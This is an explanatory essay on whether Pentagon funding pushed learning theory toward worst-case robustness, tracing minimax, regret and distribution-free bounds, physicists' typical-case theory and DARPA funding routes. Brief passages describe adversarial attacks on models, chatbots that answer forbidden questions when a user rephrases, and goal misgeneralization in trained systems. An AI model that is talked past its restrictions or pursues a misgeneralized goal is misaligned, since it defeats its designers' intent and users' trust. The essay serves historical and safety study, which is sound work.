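# Whether defense priorities steered learning theory toward worst-case robustness

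## What exactly is claimed, and what do worst-case and typical-case mean?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of systems that learn from data. Theorists try to prove how well a program trained on some examples, such as labeled photographs, will perform on new ones. They call this generalization. Most of the important systems today are neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and theorists still struggle to explain why these networks generalize so well.

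The United States Department of Defense was arguably the first major investor in AI, as Widder, Gururaja and Suchman point out in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), and it remains a large one. Military funders want systems that they can certify and that hold up against an enemy. The claim is that funding shaped by these priorities pulled theorists toward worst-case guarantees, at the expense of research on how networks typically generalize and what goals they learn.

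That is really four claims, and any of them could fail while the ones before it stand:

1. American defense agencies asked researchers for worst-case guarantees, meaning proofs that cover every case in a stated set, however unlikely.
2. The money changed what theorists worked on.
3. Typical-case theory, the study of what ordinary training produces on ordinary data, lost people or funds because of the change.
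4. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, lost science that it needed.

Nobody seems to have published an argument for all four. Widder and colleagues come closest. They gathered 7,187 documents from Pentagon funding calls from 2007 to 2023, read a selection closely, and argued that such calls help set the agenda of academic AI research. Some of the calls they quote sound like demands for guarantees. A 2018 call describes the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. A 2020 call on adversarial machine learning states that tiny perturbations easily defeat such networks, and a 2021 call states that they come with few guarantees about behavior. Several calls even prohibited deep learning in proposals.

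But Widder and colleagues' complaint is about militarism and does not concern the balance between kinds of theory. They also studied the agencies' calls for proposals, not what the agencies then funded. They describe influence in both directions. Techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after becoming prominent among academics, so a call is weak evidence that the funder led.

Wanting a robust system is also different from wanting a theorem. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), by a working group of defense and intelligence bodies, called the security and robustness of AI very important because attackers can deceive and manipulate models. Engineers could meet much of that need by testing and patching. *AI Forge* (2026), a guide from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) for universities that want to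 join a new program, states that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities vital for national security. This shows that DARPA intends to steer research, but it does not establish that the agency has done so.

Some critics argue that worst-case work has absorbed misdirected effort but do not mention the military as the cause. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that most papers on protecting models from malicious inputs studied toy games with no tie to a real security concern. Part of their explanation is that follow-up papers were easy to write, because the games came with a number that anyone could compute and try to beat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists three common reasons researchers give for the work: to defend against real attackers,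 to test the worst-case behavior of algorithms, and to measure progress toward human-level ability.

Published opinion on alignment is mostly contrary to the claim. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, argues that vulnerability to attack poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals, and that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average-case ability. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of chatbots that look aligned in normal use but answer a forbidden question when a user rephrases it. If people need models that stay aligned when users try to get around their restrictions, then work on the worst case is alignment work, and it has at least partly helped alignment rather than held it back as the claim alleges.

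### Three things that people call the worst case

Suppose that examples come from some probability distribution D, each one a pair of an input x and its correct answer y. A classifier f makes a prediction f(x), and a loss L scores it, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error of f is its average loss over the distribution:

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

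Nobody can compute this number exactly, because nobody knows D, so researchers estimate it on examples kept out of training. The estimate is sound if the examples are "independent and identically distributed", meaning each is a separate draw from the same D. Goodfellow (2018) observes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that most machine learning work has traditionally made this assumption.

A theorist can bring in a worst case at three different places, and arguments about the field tend to slide between them.

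The worst case can be taken over distributions. A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution D. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple example. If a tester runs one fixed classifier on n independent examples from D, then with probability at least 1 − α the error rate on those examples is within √(ln(2/α) / 2n) of the expected error. For 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, that margin is about 1.4 percentage points, whether the data are photographs or radar returns. If training used the same 10,000 examples to pick the classifier from a list of a million candidates, the guarantee has to cover all million at once, and the margin widens to about 3.0 points. The worst case here is only over distributions, and the theorem still bounds the gap between two averages, the error rate on the sample and the expected error under D.

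It can concern the inputs close to a given one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a learned system err, and a threat model states what that someone knows, wants and is able to change. In the threat model that theorists have studied most, the attacker receives an ordinary input x and may add any change δ whose size, by a fixed mathematical measure or norm, stays within a limit ε. The adversarial error is then

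R_ε(f) = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In the slides of a keynote talk, the computer scientist Aleksander Madry sets the two formulas one above the other. The lower one only adds a maximum inside the average, and people easily overlook that the average remains. Gilmer and colleagues stress that this measure is an expectation over the data, not a worst-case guarantee. It gives the share of ordinary inputs that lie within ε of a mistake, so one very rare input on which the system fails disastrously would hardly change it.

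A published figure may not even equal that share. Researchers usually search for the most harmful δ by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that this search is not guaranteed to find the true worst case. A weak search makes a model look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues report that by 2018, three papers had shown that 18 proposed protections were less robust than their inventors had thought. Certified robustness is stricter because it requires a proof, for a given input, that no permitted change alters the answer.

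Finally, it can concern whole sequences of data. In online learning, examples arrive one at a time, and an opponent may choose each one after seeing the learner's earlier answers. No distribution D is assumed, so expected error has no meaning. Theorists instead bound the regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the single best classifier in hindsight, and the bound must hold for every sequence. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) uses bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines, to illustrate the contrast. Each machine pays out at random by a fixed rule in the stochastic version, while an opponent sets the payouts in the adversarial version.

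That work places classical supervised learning, the study of classifiers trained on independent labeled examples, at the average-case end of its scale. The distribution-free bounds in the same textbooks equally justify placing it at the worst-case end. So the statement that theorists "turned to the worst case" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies what the worst case is taken over. The three formulations also differ in how well they fit a military motive. The second and third closely match an enemy who alters inputs or chooses their order. Distribution-free bounds appeal to anyone who cannot say where the next data will come from, including most civilians.

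### A classifier with 10,000 inputs

A small calculation shows how far apart the average and worst case can be. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, each with weight 0.01, and something changes every input by plus or minus 0.01. Each change moves the score up or down by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

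If the signs are random and independent, most of the movement cancels. The variances add to 10,000 × 0.0001² = 0.0001, so the standard deviation of the score's shift is 0.01. If an adversary picks the signs, nothing cancels and the shift is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0, which is 100 times that standard deviation. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, so for a million inputs with equal weights it would be 1,000.

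Suppose the score starts 0.5 above the threshold. By Hoeffding's inequality, random signs bring it down to the threshold with probability below 1 in 10^542. No one who tests the system with random noise will ever see it fail, even though an adversary can make it fail with little more than half of the permitted change.

The ratio of the worst-case shift to the typical shift varies between classifiers, so neither can be calculated from the other alone. A second classifier might put weight 1 on a single input and ignore the other 9,999. Random changes of plus or minus 0.01 shift its score by 0.01, the same typical amount as before, but the worst choice of signs also shifts it by 0.01, a hundredth of the first classifier's worst shift. The typical shift depends on the square root of the sum of the squared weights (1 for both classifiers), while the worst shift depends on the sum of their absolute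 values (100 for the first, 1 for the second).

Studying the average case requires probability theory and a good description of the noise, while studying the worst case is an optimization problem that can ignore how likely anything is. Madry's slides give a worst-case example in which a faint pattern, captioned "noise (NOT random)" and scaled by 0.005, is enough to change an image classifier's confident answer.

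### Typical behavior and learned goals

Typical-case theory aims to predict a classifier's expected error and to explain it from the kind of data, the design of the network and the way training proceeds. Anyone can already estimate the expected error of one finished classifier with a test set. The distribution-free bound above shows why a separate theory might be necessary. A network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers is one of 2^32,000,000 candidates. With 10,000 training examples, the formula allows a gap of about 3,300 percentage points between training error and expected error. No gap can exceed 100 points, so the bound is true but useless to a designer. Sharper distribution-free bounds exist, but they all leave out facts that a typical-case theorist would use, such as that the data are photographs of real things.

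A learned goal is the objective a trained system actually pursues, which may differ from the one its designers intended. Imagine a delivery robot trained only in buildings where the mail room is at the end of the corridor. It may have learned to seek the mail room or to seek the end of the corridor. Its expected error over those buildings is the same in either case, so we can't use it to tell which goal the robot learned. We can't use adversarial error either, because it covers only small changes, and a different floor plan is not a small change. In a research agenda on alignment, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences acknowledges that "we still know little about how training shapes internal representations", and a science of learned goals would have to fill much of that gap. DARPA's 2026 guide lists goal misgeneralization, in which a skill that worked in training fails in a new situation, among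 the problems DARPA wants universities to work on.

### How the Pentagon pays for research

Little of the research budget that Congress gives the Department of Defense goes to what a theorist would call research. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the total for fiscal year 2025 at $143.7 billion. The department sorts the money by type of work, from basic research (code 6.1) and applied research (6.2) up to upgrades of systems already in the field, which took the largest share. Basic research received $2.47 billion and applied research $6.25 billion, according to the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025). Those sums cover every science from materials to medicine, so they set only a very loose upper limit on funding for learning theory. For fiscal year 2027 the administration has requested less, $2.14 billion for basic research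 and $6.09 billion for applied research, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026).

DARPA is one of two main routes by which defense money reaches university theorists. It has no laboratories and works through contracts with universities, companies and others. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) describes an agency of about 100 program managers, most of whom stay for three to five years. A manager invents a program, picks the teams and can end a project early, with approval from the agency's leaders but not from an outside panel. At the National Science Foundation, by contrast, managers generally inherit their programs and select projects mainly by the rankings of expert reviewers. One DARPA manager with firm views about which mathematics matters can therefore redirect a lot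 of money quickly, though not for long, since programs have set goals and end dates. GARD, a 2019 program on attacks against machine learning, and AIQ, a 2024 program on mathematical guarantees, were both programs of this kind. Projects in AI Forge are shorter still. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, for up to one year.

The other route is a grant from one of the armed services' research offices: the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research or the Army Research Office. These grants fund basic research, often by a single professor and a few students, and leave more room for the professor's own questions. Theorists commonly combine them with civilian money. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), which looks for a balance between average and worst-case performance, acknowledges support for two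 of its researchers from both the Air Force office and the National Science Foundation.

The services also run the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a yearly competition for larger grants to teams that cross disciplines and usually universities. For MURI, the department chooses the topics and publishes a description of each. It classes the program as basic research, but Widder and colleagues argue that this label hides a good deal of military direction, because applicants learn to frame their problems as the military would. The calls of 2018, 2020 and 2021 that criticized deep learning were all MURI calls.

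## Was learning theory concerned with the worst case before deep learning?

Yes, theorists had been proving worst-case results for more than seventy years by the time deep learning became the dominant approach to machine learning, after about 2012. Their methods came from statistics, game theory and computer science. The American military funded some of this work, but several of the founding ideas were developed without its money.

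### Wald's game against Nature

In 1939 Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, published a paper that treated hypothesis testing and estimation as two cases of one "statistical decision problem". According to *Abraham Wald*, an entry in MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, the paper defined risk, Bayes rules and minimax rules. The risk of a rule is its expected loss under the unknown distribution behind the data. A Bayes rule minimizes the average risk, given some weighting of the possible distributions, while a minimax rule minimizes the largest risk across those distributions.

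If a statistician sees 100 tosses of a coin and must estimate its probability of heads, the obvious estimate is the share of heads. Its risk, or expected squared error, is 0.0025 for a fair coin and 0.0009 for a coin that lands heads one time in ten. The minimax rule adds five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails before taking the share, and its risk is about 0.0021 for every coin. This is lower than the obvious estimate's risk only if the true probability is between about 0.29 and 0.71. A statistician who knows nothing about coins therefore has some reason to use the minimax rule, but should ignore it if most coins are known to be lopsided.

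In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald treated statistical decisions as a game in which the statistician picks a rule and Nature picks the distribution. He conceded that Nature has no wish to hurt anyone, but thought it reasonable to "behave as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk" because her choice is unknown. The opponent in his theory therefore represents ignorance, not an enemy. Even without assuming the worst, Wald found the game useful for studying Bayes rules, which minimize average risk. It helped him show that, under very general conditions, for any rule that is not a Bayes rule, some Bayes rule does at least as well against every distribution and better against at least one.

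The Office of Naval Research sponsored Wald's book, and he thanked it for generous support. But the office was founded in 1946, seven years after he defined minimax rules, so the Navy paid for the full theory but cannot have prompted the idea. Wald had few other possible sponsors, since the law creating the National Science Foundation took effect only in May 1950, the month he signed the preface. Game theory also predates the office. Dantzig (1956), in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem*, dates John von Neumann's foundations for it to between 1928 and 1941, though historians disagree about how much Wald's minimax principle owed to von Neumann.

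The government paid for Wald's work during the war. He belonged to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia, along with Milton Friedman, Harold Hotelling and Leonard Savage. The Applied Mathematics Panel of the Office of Scientific Research and Development supported the group, according to its director of research, who is quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020). That office was a civilian organization, as *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* points out, although it worked for the war effort.

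Wald's main wartime achievement, sequential analysis, was largely about average performance. An inspector who uses it tests items from a batch one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. Suppose that 5 percent of the items in a good batch are defective and 15 percent in a bad one, and that the inspector tolerates a 5 percent chance of each kind of mistake. By Wald's approximations, the inspector will test an average of about 52 items if the batch is good and 38 if it is bad. An inspector who fixes the number in advance needs roughly 90. The sequential method therefore reduces testing on average, though an unlucky inspector may test more than 90 items. The war was a "long interruption" to Wald's work on minimax rules, according to a second MacTutor page.

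### Games played many times

The regret bounds of online learning, which hold for every sequence of data, trace back to two results of the 1950s. David Blackwell, a mathematician at Howard University, spent the summers of 1948 to 1950 at the RAND Corporation, according to the University of Illinois Department of Statistics' *David H. Blackwell* (2020). RAND then worked mainly for the Air Force. By 1954, several summers of work there had made him a leading expert on games, according to Amstat News (2020). In September 1954 he submitted *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956).

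In Blackwell's games, each round yields a list of numbers instead of a single score. Blackwell asked whether a player can force the average list into a chosen target set, whatever the opponent does. Katz's *Infinitely Repeatable Games* later took this problem further. Blackwell proved that the player can do so for a convex target by a simple procedure. Whenever the average is outside the target, the player finds the flat boundary that touches the target at the point nearest the average and separates the two. The player then chooses a random mix of moves that puts the next expected payoff on the target's side of that boundary. If such a mix always exists, the average converges to the target. This yields a regret bound when each entry in the list records how much better some fixed alternative would have done and the target is the set of all lists with no positive entry. *Vector-Valued Zero-Sum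 Games and Approachability* (2023) traces this connection.

RAND probably helped draw Blackwell to games, and this is the best evidence in the early history that the military influenced what a theorist studied. It is much weaker evidence that military needs shaped the theorem. Blackwell said he looked at real problems to find interesting mathematics, simplified them until they no longer resembled the originals, and doubted that his results had any applications. A neighboring problem is more closely tied to combat. *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959) describes how a game of this type arose when an operations research group had to analyze the movement of forces in battle.

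James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, reached the regret result by a different method. If a learner each day trusts whichever of two forecasters has the better record, an opponent who can predict this choice can make the trusted forecaster wrong and the other one right. After 1,000 days the learner has made 1,000 mistakes, while the better forecaster has made at most 500. In Hannan's solution, published in 1957, the learner responds to a smoothed version of the record with some randomness added, so that the opponent cannot exploit small changes in who is ahead. The learner's average regret then falls toward zero. A sharper bound from the 1990s limits the expected total regret to √(T ln N / 2) for N forecasters over T rounds, with a loss of at most 1 per round. For 10 forecasters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107 extra mistakes, or roughly 1 percent of the rounds.

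*A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) gives Hannan's account of where the idea came from. A teacher at Michigan used to rattle the coins in his pocket and challenge the class to estimate them, which set Hannan thinking about how to pool information from one day to the next. He pursued the question in his doctoral work under Herbert Robbins and turned to repeated games after 1953. In his account, the Navy became involved only in 1956, when he spent a year at Stanford working on Office of Naval Research contracts for keeping ships supplied. He remembered that work as leading nowhere.

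Military sponsors did support this type of research later. The Army, Navy, Air Force and NASA jointly funded Johns's *Two-Action Compound Decision Problems* and Swain's *Bounds and Rates of Convergence for the Extended Compound Estimation Problem* (1965), two Stanford studies of the kind of problem that Robbins had given Hannan. A military program for electronics research supported Subert's *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature* (1967). But computer scientists and economists rediscovered Hannan's strategy in the 1990s without at first recognizing it as his. Modern online learning is hard to trace to this military funding if several of the people who built the field did not know the earlier work.

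### Guarantees without a model of the data

Learning theory in the narrower sense began in Moscow in the 1960s, with Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis at the Institute of Control Sciences. They studied when a classifier's error on a sample is close to its expected error for every classifier in a class at once. Their theorem, published in full in 1971, holds for any distribution. No American agency was involved. The institute may well have had Soviet military customers, but that would support a claim about armies in general, not the one about the Pentagon.

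The founding work in the United States was Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learnable concepts, for which he had a grant from the National Science Foundation. In the version textbooks now use, a program can learn a class of concepts if, for every concept in the class and every distribution of the data, it has probability at least 1 − δ of finding a classifier with expected error at most ε. Its running time must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Valiant was a complexity theorist, and complexity theorists normally judge an algorithm by the input on which it runs slowest. His definition applies the same worst-case standard to data, because the program must succeed on every distribution.

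Navy money arrived a year later, with a 1985 Office of Naval Research grant that Pitt and Valiant acknowledged in their work on which concepts a program can learn in reasonable time. Valiant also had National Science Foundation and Guggenheim support. They described learning as "in a very strong sense" when the guarantee holds for any distribution of examples. The Navy office helped the field grow by supporting other theorists who extended the model in the late 1980s, but Valiant had already set the worst-case definition.

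The simplest guarantee of this kind takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a learner sees n examples and then picks a function from a finite class H. For any one function, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that its error on the sample differs from its expected error by more than t at no more than 2·exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to at least one function in H is at most |H| times as large. Set that product equal to δ and solve for t:

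t = √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no function in the class has a gap larger than t between its error on the sample and its expected error. For n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a million candidate functions, t is about 0.013, so a classifier with 4 percent error on the sample has an expected error below 5.4 percent. With the same n and δ, t is about 15 for a network with a million 32-bit parameters, far above any possible error rate. Reducing t to 0.05 for that network would take about 4.4 billion examples. With only 50,000 examples, getting t that low would require a class small enough that about 355 bits can specify any function in it, which is the size of eleven of the network's parameters.

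Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended the approach to infinite classes. They replaced the number of functions with the number of different ways the functions can label a sample, which is often far smaller. The resulting bounds are still very loose for large networks, and this became a pressing problem once those networks began to generalize well.

Theorists accepted these bounds because they require no model of the data. Nobody could write down the distribution of photographs, medical records or English sentences, so a theorem that needed one would have been useless to most people with a learning problem. The distribution-free theorem needs only independent examples from a single source. It also gives theorists a common scale for comparing classes of functions. Theorists proved matching lower bounds too, showing that for any learning method there is some distribution on which it needs nearly as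 many examples as the upper bound allows. The bounds are therefore fairly tight for the worst distribution, but they are loose for photographs because photographs don't come from that distribution.

### The physicists' alternative

A typical-case theory of learning existed at the time. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner treated the adjustable weights of a simple network like the particles of a physical system. A physicist can't track every particle in a gas but can predict its pressure, because random differences average out when there are enough particles. Gardner calculated the volume of weight settings that fit a typical set of random examples. For a single-layer network with N weights, this volume shrinks to zero at 2N examples, so such a network can typically store at most 2N.

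H. Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby applied the approach to generalization in 1992. They had a "student" network learn from random inputs labeled by a "teacher" network of the same kind, and calculated the student's typical error from the number of examples per weight. If a single-layer student has 1,000 weights and 50,000 examples, the inputs point in all directions equally often, and the student is chosen at random from the networks that fit every example, the physicists' formula gives a typical error of about 1.25 percent. A standard distribution-free bound for the same student guarantees only that the error is at most 32 percent. The physicists also found that if every weight must be either +1 or −1, the typical error drops abruptly to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight, which a smoothly falling bound cannot show.

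One reason this approach attracted fewer computer scientists was that it needed assumptions about the data that the distribution-free theorems did not. The 1.25 percent figure depends on the assumed inputs and on the student having the same design as the teacher, and no one could say how close real photographs came to either assumption. The proofs were also incomplete. Physicists often relied on the replica method, which solves a problem for a whole number of copies of a system and then extrapolates to zero copies. They trusted its answers, but mathematicians had not justified the method. Each new network design also needed a long calculation, and the work mostly appeared in physics journals.

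Those obstacles would have existed no matter who funded the research. Learning theorists also worked with the physicists rather than excluding them. In the mid-1990s David Haussler and Michael Kearns, both prominent in the distribution-free tradition, joined Seung and Tishby to derive rigorous versions of the physicists' learning curves. A funder could still have shifted the balance between the two traditions, but to show that one did, a historian would need evidence that sponsors rejected typical-case proposals or that theorists gave up such work for better-funded topics.

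### A similar turn in control engineering

Control engineering, the design of systems that keep aircraft, reactors and other machines stable, moved in the opposite order, from the average case to the worst case. In the 1960s its leading method assumed a known linear model of the machine and random noise with a bell-curve distribution, and produced the controller that performed best on average. In 1977 Michael Safonov and Michael Athans showed that when this controller can measure the machine's full state, the system remains stable even if the strength of the machine's response rises without limit or falls by half.

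Most real controllers must estimate the system's state from noisy sensors. In 1978 John Doyle showed that stability margins are then no longer guaranteed.

Doyle's counterexample is a machine with two state variables, run by the controller with the best possible average performance under a model of the machine. Its parameters are a weight q on the machine's errors and a noise level σ. Let f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the machine's true response is m times the modeled response, the system can be stable only if 1 + (1 − m)·f·d is positive. When q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, so the system becomes unstable if the true response is more than 1 percent stronger than the model assumes. Increasing q and σ shrinks this margin toward zero.

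Over the next decade many theorists turned to robust control, which requires a controller to keep every machine within a stated distance of the model stable. In 1981 George Zames introduced one of the field's main tools, a method that minimizes the largest amplification of any disturbance instead of the average.

Aerospace needs probably contributed to this turn. Doyle consulted for Honeywell, which made flight controls, and an aircraft's response changes with its speed, altitude and load. But an employer's business is weak evidence of who paid for a theorem or why its author proved it. Zames worked at McGill University in Canada, and Doyle's calculation gave the designer of a chemical plant as much reason for concern as the designer of a fighter. Military funding evidently did not commit a field to the worst case, since the Air Force Office of Scientific Research also supported Rudolf Kalman's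 1960 paper on filtering, which supplied the state-estimation part of the average-case method.

### Older than the programs

Wald, Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Valiant had established the habit of analyzing the worst case by 1984. DARPA launched GARD in 2019 and AIQ followed in 2024, so neither program can have started that habit.

Older military money may still have helped, though it usually came after the idea. The Navy sponsored Wald's book eleven years after his first paper on minimax rules, and Valiant's work a year after he published his model. Blackwell is the exception, since his summers at RAND came before his theorem. The Office of Naval Research may have kept learning theory alive and helped train its next generation, but it funded work that theorists already wanted to do.

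The founders of learning theory worried about unknown distributions and unpredictable sequences, but none of them studied an attacker who makes a small, carefully chosen change to a single input, which is the central threat in GARD. Robust control comes closest, but there the small change is an error in the engineer's model rather than an attacker's choice. Defense programs could therefore have changed which worst case theorists studied, even though they did not introduce worst-case analysis.

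## By what routes can a military funder change what theorists study?

A military agency can influence which theorems people try to prove. It does so through the way it words problems, the metrics it chooses, the proposals it accepts, the students it supports and the communities that form around its programs. Historians and social scientists have documented cases of each, though mostly in fields other than learning theory.

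### The wording of problems

An agency that offers money for research has to describe a problem, and applicants have to show that their work would help solve it. To study how the Pentagon does this for AI, Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 calls from grants.gov, the federal government's public database. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, then kept only PDF files, which left 7,187 documents. The Word files they dropped were mostly instructions and templates.

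The researchers used three computational tools to decide which documents to read closely. A search engine found keywords and filtered the results by date and agency. A clustering program grouped funding calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often because they came from the same program in different years. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes by which words tended to occur together. The researchers then followed three basic research programs over time: MURI, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship for individual professors, and the Minerva Research Initiative for social science. They also read a selection of DARPA calls about AI on the battlefield, from a search that returned 101 results for 2010 to 2023.

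Many calls followed a pattern that the researchers named "one small problem". The funder praises an existing method, points to a limit that matters in military conditions, and asks for research to overcome it. In a 2011 MURI call, the objection was that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" rather than average people with emotions. A 2021 call described reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, as dramatically successful at games such as chess and Go, but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems. This pattern lets an agency justify what it has already spent while directing the next round of work toward its own needs.

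Academic fashions clearly influenced the calls. Control theory was prominent in the MURI calls of the late 2000s, and big data and network science replaced it around 2012. Over several revisions of a 2013 Minerva call, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. The fellowship's neuroscience topic covered sleep-deprived soldiers and recovery from brain injury in 2016, but later versions dealt mostly with uses in AI.

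Widder and colleagues conclude that funders and researchers enlist each other, since each side adopts the other's terms. If this is right, the two sides could have together produced a turn toward worst-case theory, which is a weaker claim than that defense priorities steered the field.

The researchers say their readings are indicative, not quantitative, so the study does not establish how common the pattern is. They acknowledge that studying the contracts that followed would deepen the work. They also did not test for a turn to worst-case theory. A funder can use a call to point out "one small problem" with a method's average performance as easily as with its lack of guarantees. The complaint about game theory even favors the typical case, since its aim is a better account of average people.

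### The choice of metrics

A funder can change a field by deciding how to measure success, without mentioning any particular theory. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) describes such a change in natural language processing, based on interviews with 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Senior faculty recalled an early period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables and people judged a demonstration by whether any machine had done such a thing before. Benchmarks, shared tests with a score, spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One interviewee credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, with making scores a condition of funding and checking them every year.

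The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this helped. Some regretted that DARPA stopped funding ideas that did not score well immediately, and linked this to the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Others said that shared tests brought researchers together and helped them abandon elegant methods that performed poorly.

These interviews are good evidence that a funder can affect how a field judges its work, but they leave DARPA's share of responsibility unclear. The account of Tether's role comes from one interviewee, and others named two DARPA program managers, Charles Wayne and J. Allen Sears, as key figures. The Penn Treebank, a dataset that set off a long competition for better scores, came out in 1993, eight years before Tether took over. Some interviewees attributed benchmarks to the arrival of statistical methods, while others thought the community had become too large to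 judge work through personal contacts. Widder and colleagues cite the interviews as showing that the Pentagon "meaningfully affected" the field, but this is not an independent judgment, because Widder and Gururaja worked on both studies.

Probably the clearest case of DARPA changing an AI field fits poorly with the claim that defense priorities steered theory toward worst-case robustness. The agency pushed researchers to improve benchmark scores, which are normally averages over test examples. It also rewarded measurement more than proof, and may have made both worst-case and average-case theory less attractive.

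### The selection of proposals

Some programs leave the topic fairly open and steer research by choosing whom to fund. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship invites "blue sky" research with no specific product in mind, but also requires a connection to long-term national security needs. Widder and colleagues infer from such wording that proposals closer to the department's aims do better. A funder can also rule out a method, as the calls that barred deep learning did. Those calls offered little to neural network theorists, whether they studied worst-case or typical behavior.

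Oreskes (2020), in *Science on a Mission*, examines how this kind of selection affected American oceanography. The Navy was the main funder of marine research in the United States during the Cold War, and it wanted to know about the seafloor and the water its submarines traveled through. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives the example of Frederick Aldrich, a marine scientist who proposed in 1965 to look for giant squid with *Alvin*, a Navy-funded submersible, but studying sea life was not a priority for the Navy.

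The same money led to important discoveries. Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of the book, also titled *Science on a Mission*, describes how problems with sonar drew attention to the thermocline, a layer where water temperature changes rapidly. Almost everyone else had ignored it, and the Navy's interest contributed to a major model of deep-ocean circulation. But research on marine animals fell behind, including research on how Navy technology might harm them. When oceanographers later wanted to measure the ocean's temperature by sending sound through it, public and political pressure forced them to study the effects on marine mammals first. Scientists had almost entirely neglected such studies because they had little to do with the Navy's mission.

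This is the closest historical parallel to the idea that typical-case theory lost out to worst-case theory. A rejected or ignored proposal is weak evidence by itself, because every funder turns down good ideas. Oreskes' argument is strong because the Navy dominated the field, so a biologist who wanted to use a deep-sea submersible had few alternatives.

Learning theorists have more choice, because they can apply to the National Science Foundation or work in industry. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) reports that large technology companies contribute around a quarter of the publications at academic AI conferences. It also reports that the Defense Department accounted for 95 percent of federal AI-related funding in 2023, with a potential value of $4.3 billion. These figures cover AI-related spending in general, so they are weak evidence about who funds learning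 theory.

### The training of students

A grant that supports graduate students can affect a field long after the money ends, because people often keep working on what they learned to do first. The 2024 fellowship call lists training students "for the defense workforce" among its aims. At some universities, the Pentagon pays for much of the research that students could join. It provides 42 percent of Carnegie Mellon University's research funding, according to Widder and colleagues.

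American physics after the Second World War shows how much public policy can increase the number of researchers in a field. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the historian Kaiser (2020) showed that the number of new physics doctorates grew about twice as fast as the number across all fields. A larger population of young adults cannot explain this, since the share of Americans aged 25 to 29 was falling while physics enrollments rose. Kaiser attributes the growth to deliberate policies and incentives. This shows that public policy produced more physicists, but not that it changed which problems they chose.

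Historians have argued about military funding's effect on the choice of research problems since 1987, when Paul Forman published a long article on national security and American physics. By his figures, as reported by Kaiser, funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the 15 years starting just before World War II. Defense-related agencies supplied 96 percent of it in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, counting the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body that ran the nuclear weapons complex. Their share rose even though the National Science Foundation was created between those years. Forman held that this money redirected physics toward military needs, while physicists continued to believe that they chose their own problems. More than twenty years after the collapse of the Soviet Union, the online magazine Berfrois described scholars as still arguing sharply over what Forman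 called the "distorting" effects of military funding.

Kevles gave the best-known reply in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990). He agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons, but argued that physics flourished and diversified under them. Particle physics grew, and so did fields with direct military uses, such as microelectronics. Calling the result a distortion implies some idea of what physics would have become without the money, which nobody can observe.

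The disagreement depends partly on what one counts. If a topic's share of the physics budget fell from 50 percent to 10 percent while the whole budget grew 25-fold, the topic would still receive five times as much money as before. Forman could fairly say that the field had changed direction, and Kevles that the topic had prospered. Similarly, a fall in the share of learning theory papers about typical generalization would not be enough to show displacement. A historian would also need to know whether the number of people working on it fell, or grew less than it otherwise would have.

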